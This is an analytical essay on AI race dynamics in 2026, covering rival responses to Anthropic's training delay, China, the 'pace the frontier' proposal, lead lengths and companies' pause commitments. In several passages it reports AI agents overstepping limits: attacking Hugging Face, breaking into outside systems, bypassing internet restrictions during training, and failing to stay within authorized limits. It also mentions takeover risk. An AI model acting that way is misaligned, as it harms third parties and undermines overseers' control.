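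*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, credited Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. The paper took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The delay may well have been a sincere signal, but it did not keep chatbots off the market for long.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap reasoning model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would speed up in response and "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but Altman had written ten days before his DeepSeek remark that o3-mini would come out in about two weeks. Someone who knew only the two launch dates might have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's release prompted OpenAI's.

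Google's launches in autumn 2026 could be misread in the same way. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile piece from a partisan site, contrasted Anthropic's delayed training run with the four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October. Google released the last of them on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's essay about the delay. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches, but Google must have started training those models long before that. The launches show that Google had not stopped, but not that it sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's delay.

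No comparable internal document has become public about how Anthropic's launches affected its rivals' schedules, but there is indirect evidence that Anthropic thinks it has such effects. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that a company sets a more powerful example from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". And when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, called that information a possible "roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced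 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity, and a company has an incentive to describe its trade secrets as dangerous.

Launches bring forward rivals' releases and can shorten their safety reviews. It is less clear how far they bring forward the training of more powerful systems, because all the companies were also responding to cheaper computing, eager investors and the discovery that larger models worked better. There is very little evidence that rivals will ignore an actor's acceleration.

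### Is China racing to superintelligence?

For the United States, the question is usually whether China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in such a race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Technology companies do much of the lobbying for this view, and they gain if Washington believes it.

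They say only that China does not look like a racer "at any rate in public", and they cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025, with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. Some of this talk comes from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence. He said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already planned for AI and computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder has said for years that his company's aim is AGI.

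This is the best evidence against Rendall and colleagues, and it is stronger than it may look. They mainly discuss the Chinese government's intentions, but companies rather than the government started the American race. A country could reach superintelligence through commercial competition without its leaders ever deciding to. On the other hand, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a national plan to reach superintelligence first and keep the advantage.

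Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That figure measures how long Chinese companies take to match models that already exist. They might take much longer to go beyond them, since a follower can learn from the leader's published research and sometimes trains its own model on the answers of the leader's. If the leader slowed down, the follower would have less to copy. Zvi makes the related argument that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks when judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier a long way by itself.

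The evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies compete hard and that some of them want to build superintelligence, but not the claim that Beijing would race to build it regardless of what the United States did. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could prompt China to race, much as the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to turn a small atomic bomb project into a large one.

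### The call to pace the frontier

In a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of American AI companies asked the government to help the companies slow down together. Their proposal assumes that each company would slow down if it could see the others doing the same.

Amodei took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, he feared a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.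 But he wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
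3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted to keep the American lead. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as this lead allows, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

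If the lead is six to 12 months, a slowdown confined to democracies could use up all of it without providing the year or two he hopes for. To get that time, he needs chip controls to lengthen the lead, Chinese companies to slow down because they have less to copy, or China to join the slowdown. But chip controls make it harder to persuade China to join, since the offer amounts to slowing down together while China stays behind. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. A laggard usually wants something in return for staying behind, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe.

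### Who agreed

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that rivals responded to the essay the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. Hassabis endorsed only a general direction. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model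 to build the next one.

Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Trump rejected a slowdown outright and said that winning was what mattered.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, told Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they were after favourable regulation or votes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf still agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he denied that anything about the future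 of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable. On that view, whether "someone will build it anyway" depends on the rules governments set.

### What followed by December

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Neither agreement requires anyone to build more slowly, but both could make a later slowdown easier to arrange, because the governments would have a way to contact each other and outsiders could confirm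 what the companies were doing.

Anthropic carried out its first step in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Zvi calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept its promise of employee-like access, because companies have intellectual property to hide.

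METR's separate assessment of research speed found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reported. Much of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the finding does not show that he broke his word. But a company that had doubled its speed would have to halve it to return to its earlier pace. Cutting it by a quarter would still leave the company moving one and a half times as fast as before.

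Anthropic went beyond a promise and delayed its next training run by six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, with an exemption for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety, and notes that the company released new models in September and November as the delay was taking shape.

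According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the period. American rivals could not gain by skipping the wait, but the law would not bind Chinese companies. If American developers made two large advances a year and waited 90 days after each, they could lose up to six months a year, which equals Amodei's lower estimate of their lead. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

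Within hours of the November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded with another proposal, suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. Altman had already postponed OpenAI's share sale in September, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. That action had a real cost, but it removed a source of commercial pressure rather than slowing any research. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some evaluations that summer because their agents had got loose, not in response to each other.

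Tech Trenches recounts an earlier case of restraint. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. Its rivals used the time to catch up. Anthropic had not asked them to hold back too, and they had not promised to.

A company has a commercial reason to speed up when its rival does, but also to carry on when its rival slows down. Evidence that launches provoke rivals to speed up therefore does not show that pauses lead them to slow down. For restraint to spread, companies need another reason to slow down, such as a law, pressure from employees, or a shared fear of an accident.

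Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, rivals' behaviour is the obstacle, and better verification could change his mind. If he would not, because he values the benefits of AI too highly or trusts Anthropic to build it safely, no promise from China would persuade him to support one.

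Anthropic's prospectus disclosed on 26 October that the company had delayed a training run. Finding out whether any rival slowed down in response would require comparing the companies' internal schedules from before and after the disclosure. Embedded evaluators could do this if they worked in more than one company and had permission to publish the dates.

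## Would the leader keep a lead and spend it on safety?

If rivals carry on when a careful company slows down, the company has only until they catch up to work on safety. Benevolent preemption therefore works only if the company's lead is at least as long as the safety work takes. The company also has to know roughly how long its lead is, or a careless rival may release a system while the company is still testing its own. And it has to stop capability work while it is ahead, when it has the most to gain by continuing.

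### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it reported that the top place on this index had changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If the leader had the same chance of losing the top place each week, only about 8% of stays would last six months or more.

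In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi's *AI #194* called the world's most powerful model. A week later, *AI #195* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable on Epoch's index and was three points behind on a similar one from the company Artificial Analysis. By Epoch's measure, Anthropic had been ahead for about a week.

Leads over less careful developers may be longer. Edwards and Emberson (2026), also writing for Epoch, put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best models overall. This gap matters because the least careful users can remove the safeguards from a model they download. Amodei estimated that American models led Chinese ones by six to 12 months at most, and thought American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

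How much time Anthropic has therefore depends on which rivals it considers careless. If it trusts OpenAI and Google to be careful, the three might have several months to share, provided they all agree to stop. If it thinks OpenAI is careless, it probably has only weeks. Benevolent preemptors have most often wanted to beat their closest competitors, over whom they have the shortest leads. Pooling the lead, as Plan C proposes, would help, but Alexander concedes that the careful companies might not agree.

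### What public releases hide

Rankings of released models can be wrong about which company is ahead, because a company that tests its models for longer before release looks further behind than it is. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and tests it until June. Company B finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in May. To outsiders, B appears to take the lead in May, although A had its model three months before B did.

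The companies themselves can make the opposite mistake and overestimate their lead. Each knows what it has built but sees only what its rivals have released. If two equally advanced companies each keep a new model private for three months, both may think they are three months ahead. A company that planned to spend its lead on safety could then pause for three months and fall behind.

In November OpenAI published figures that could help with this. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that they showed how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next piece of text from ten equally likely options. A developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, long before release.

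A fair comparison of perplexity would require the companies to use the same text and divide it into the same units, and it would still miss whatever the models learned in later stages of training. Zvi, in *AI #197*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model. Judging by his experience, a company could lead on perplexity while its model is worse at the work people want done.

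A company might also lie, or say nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". Until similar systems exist for AI, a company deciding when to stop has to guess how far behind its rivals are.

### Automated research and stolen models

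Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader may pull further ahead in capability, as many people expect, without gaining any more time. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when it builds a system that triples the speed of its research. Over the next three months it does nine months of work at its old pace. Then its rival builds an equally good system, triples its own speed, and does the same work in three months. The leader is still three months ahead, although the gap between the two companies' systems is now three times as large.

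In this example, stopping for three months means giving up nine months of progress at the old speed. That makes stopping harder, but the three months may also be more useful, because the same system could speed up safety research.

The lead would grow if the rival could not keep pace, perhaps because it had fewer chips. It would shrink if the leader sold access to its system and the rival used it for research. A leader can prevent this by keeping the system to itself, but it then loses the revenue from selling access.

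These effects may not be far off. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it might "imminently" see what its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. He also reports that, after METR published findings on Anthropic's research speed, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a material risk of AI takeover within six to 12 months. Zvi advises people to prepare for upheaval in 2027 but also for a fairly normal 2029. With timing this uncertain, a company with a seven-week lead would have to choose the right seven weeks to use for safety work from a period of two years or more.

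Theft could end a lead in a day. A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a rival that copies them has the model. If the leader did not notice the theft, it would keep pausing in the belief that it was still ahead. Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers. This method, called distillation, takes longer than theft and usually produces a weaker model. Zvi describes fraudulent distillation on a massive scale, with Astra as the new favourite target. Keeping a model private makes distillation much harder, but it doesn't stop a thief who can get into the company's computers from copying the weights.

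A leader that plans to pause for safety work needs good security first. Otherwise a rival could steal the system during the pause and release it without that work.

### How much time safety needs

Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligent system safe, and people disagree widely about what a short lead could achieve. In the exchange that Zvi abridges, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka replied that he found it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve alignment alone with an expected lead of six to 12 months and then "declare the end of history".

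Besides objecting to the schedule, Habryka did not want one group of friends to bet everything on a system it had built by itself. He also thought that a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory that was working towards superintelligence. That would be another way to gain time, besides outrunning the rival. Alexander replied that this applied only in the small fraction of cases where the American government took alignment very seriously and China did not.

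The learning curve from Tan's model can show what the two men would have to disagree about. In the earlier example, a year of safety research removed about 14% of the remaining risk. That number was invented, but it is a starting point for estimating how much AI systems would have to speed up safety research during the pause.

| Lead spent entirely on safety | Risk removed at the original speed | Risk removed at ten times the speed | Speed-up needed to remove 90% |
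|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 12% | 184 times |
| Seven weeks | 2% | 18% | 114 times |
| Six months | 7% | 53% | 31 times |
| Twelve months | 14% | 78% | 15 times |

Alexander's overall estimate of the risk is 25%. Cutting it to 10% would take a little over seven months of research at ten times the original speed, which is within the range Habryka mentioned. Doing it in one month would take about 73 times the original speed. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a short lead will be enough if one expects AI systems to speed up safety research enormously, but not if one expects them to help about as much as good assistants do.

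Zvi agrees with Alexander that success would mean the company combining ordinary methods until its AI could take over the alignment research, after which the system's alignment might begin to reinforce itself. He is far from sure this would work. In November he reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If models speed up capability research more than safety research, they help a rival trying to catch up more than a leader that has stopped to work on safety.

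CA23 predicts that the problem will be the length of Anthropic's lead, which will probably be less than a month. This is one writer's forecast, but it is plausible given that the median stay at the top is seven weeks. CA23 also allows that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but then there would be little alignment work to use the lead for.

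Even if a lead of a few months is far too short to solve alignment, it could still help with other dangers by giving people time to repair software before others can attack it. In early December Zvi described a joint statement in which the American government and companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. He warned that AI will gain other unexpected abilities, and that some could have terrifying consequences if American companies' private models were not far ahead.

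The company also needs to decide what it will do with the system when the lead runs out. Zvi expects strong pressure to hand power over to a superintelligence, even an aligned one, once it exists. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning such a handover, but Zvi thinks it has no plan for what comes afterwards. If he is right, the company would have to use part of its lead to decide that too.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

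In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that is almost the reverse of benevolent preemption. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

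Under this promise, a careful company in second place would give up the race and add its people and chips to the leader's. The leader would gain a longer lead and would no longer have to worry about that rival. The promise would do nothing about a careless leader, so a company could make it and still race against one.

The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies for its help. Its managers would have to conclude that the rival was both careful and close to success, and then help it win, even though investors had put in money for OpenAI to win. Pride and financial interest lead companies to overrate their own safety, and would also make them slow to recognize that a rival was careful.

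OpenAI still had the charter on its website in 2025, but there is no public sign that it has ever applied the clause. The closest thing to a test was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, according to Reuters, approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The board acted because it had lost confidence in Altman, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI.

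By late 2026, the trigger for OpenAI to help a rival no longer looked remote. Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. Outside reviewers had graded Anthropic slightly above OpenAI on safety. OpenAI acted as a competitor that November, and it could still argue that no one had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to deserve its help.

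OpenAI later said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe dangers. Before relaxing the requirements, OpenAI promised to confirm that the danger had really changed. It also promised to publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing them and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

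### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's main promise, made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, was to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, whoever was ahead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the policy's only binding commitment.

The commitment had exceptions from early on. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Someone who expects a careless rival to build the system anyway would reason the same way.

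Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the promise, it now publishes safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades its own progress towards them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that the world is no safer when one company pauses while the rest of the industry races ahead, according to Tech Trenches. Tech Trenches accepts this logic but objects that the most safety-focused company in the industry made the promise freely and dropped it once it became a disadvantage.

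Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, in the same month that it raised $30 billion. By the end of May it was worth $965 billion. Tech Trenches does not claim that the rising value caused the change, and the dates cannot show that it did. But the larger a company grows, the more it gives up by keeping a promise to stop, so honouring the 2023 promise in 2026 would have meant giving up far more than when Anthropic made it.

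Nathan Calvin's list of objections, which Zvi reproduces, includes the loss of Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Such rules are especially relevant to a plan for spending a lead on safety, because during the lead the most dangerous system exists only inside the company. Alexander noted in March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, that Anthropic had shown interest in a mutual pause but that the new policy did not explicitly commit to one. He thought protesters were reasonable to ask for that commitment, though very unlikely to get it.

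A supporter of Plan C could defend the new policy, because Plan C asks a company to stop only when it has a lead to use up, and Anthropic might still pause in that case. A company that stopped without a lead would fall behind. But Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. If it required three months over its nearest competitor, it would seldom have qualified by Epoch's measure, and the promise would rarely apply.

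The policy's history is also relevant to how much anyone should trust a promise to slow down later. Anthropic changed its 2023 promise when keeping it seemed likely to weaken its competitive position. Under Plan C, the company would have to accept that risk, with far more at stake and perhaps only a few weeks to decide.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, so their conduct can be compared with their promises. OpenAI's first large pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward, usually after pretraining) meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause may have delayed later models, but it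 did not delay Astra's release for long.

OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. It gave no end date and promised to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

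OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a real sacrifice, since the product was finished or nearly finished. But by 19 November, a little over seven weeks after the news of the shelving, Zvi was reporting the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was level with Fable on Epoch's index soon afterwards, which suggests that it lost little of its position.

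Anthropic's summer pause was similar. After its models broke into outside systems, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described these measures on 31 August, the day before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

All of these decisions followed an accident or a failed test, and the companies seem to have used the time mainly to contain their agents and tighten security. That work is useful, and a company that could not do it would have no chance of handling a superintelligence, but it is much easier than working out how to align one. Neither company stopped in order to use a lead, and a company in second place would have had much the same reasons to stop.

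Two of Anthropic's other decisions come closer to spending a lead. One was holding back Mythos, which by Amodei's account probably lost it a significant part of its lead. While it waited, Anthropic had a model that rivals lacked and did not sell it to the public, so this is the best evidence that a leading company will give up some of its position. Yet Anthropic could keep using the model and working on the next one, so it gave up sales and its public lead but not necessarily its lead in research.

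The six-week delay to pretraining goes further, because it slows the next model. It is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but it is nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so Anthropic could lose first place. Public rankings will not show the effect until the delayed model comes out.

Anthropic also disclosed the delay to investors in the prospectus for its public share sale on 19 November. The record size of the sale suggests that the disclosure did not deter them. They might be less patient with a six-month pause, particularly if a competitor released a better model during it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits, which legally allows them to stop but does not require it.
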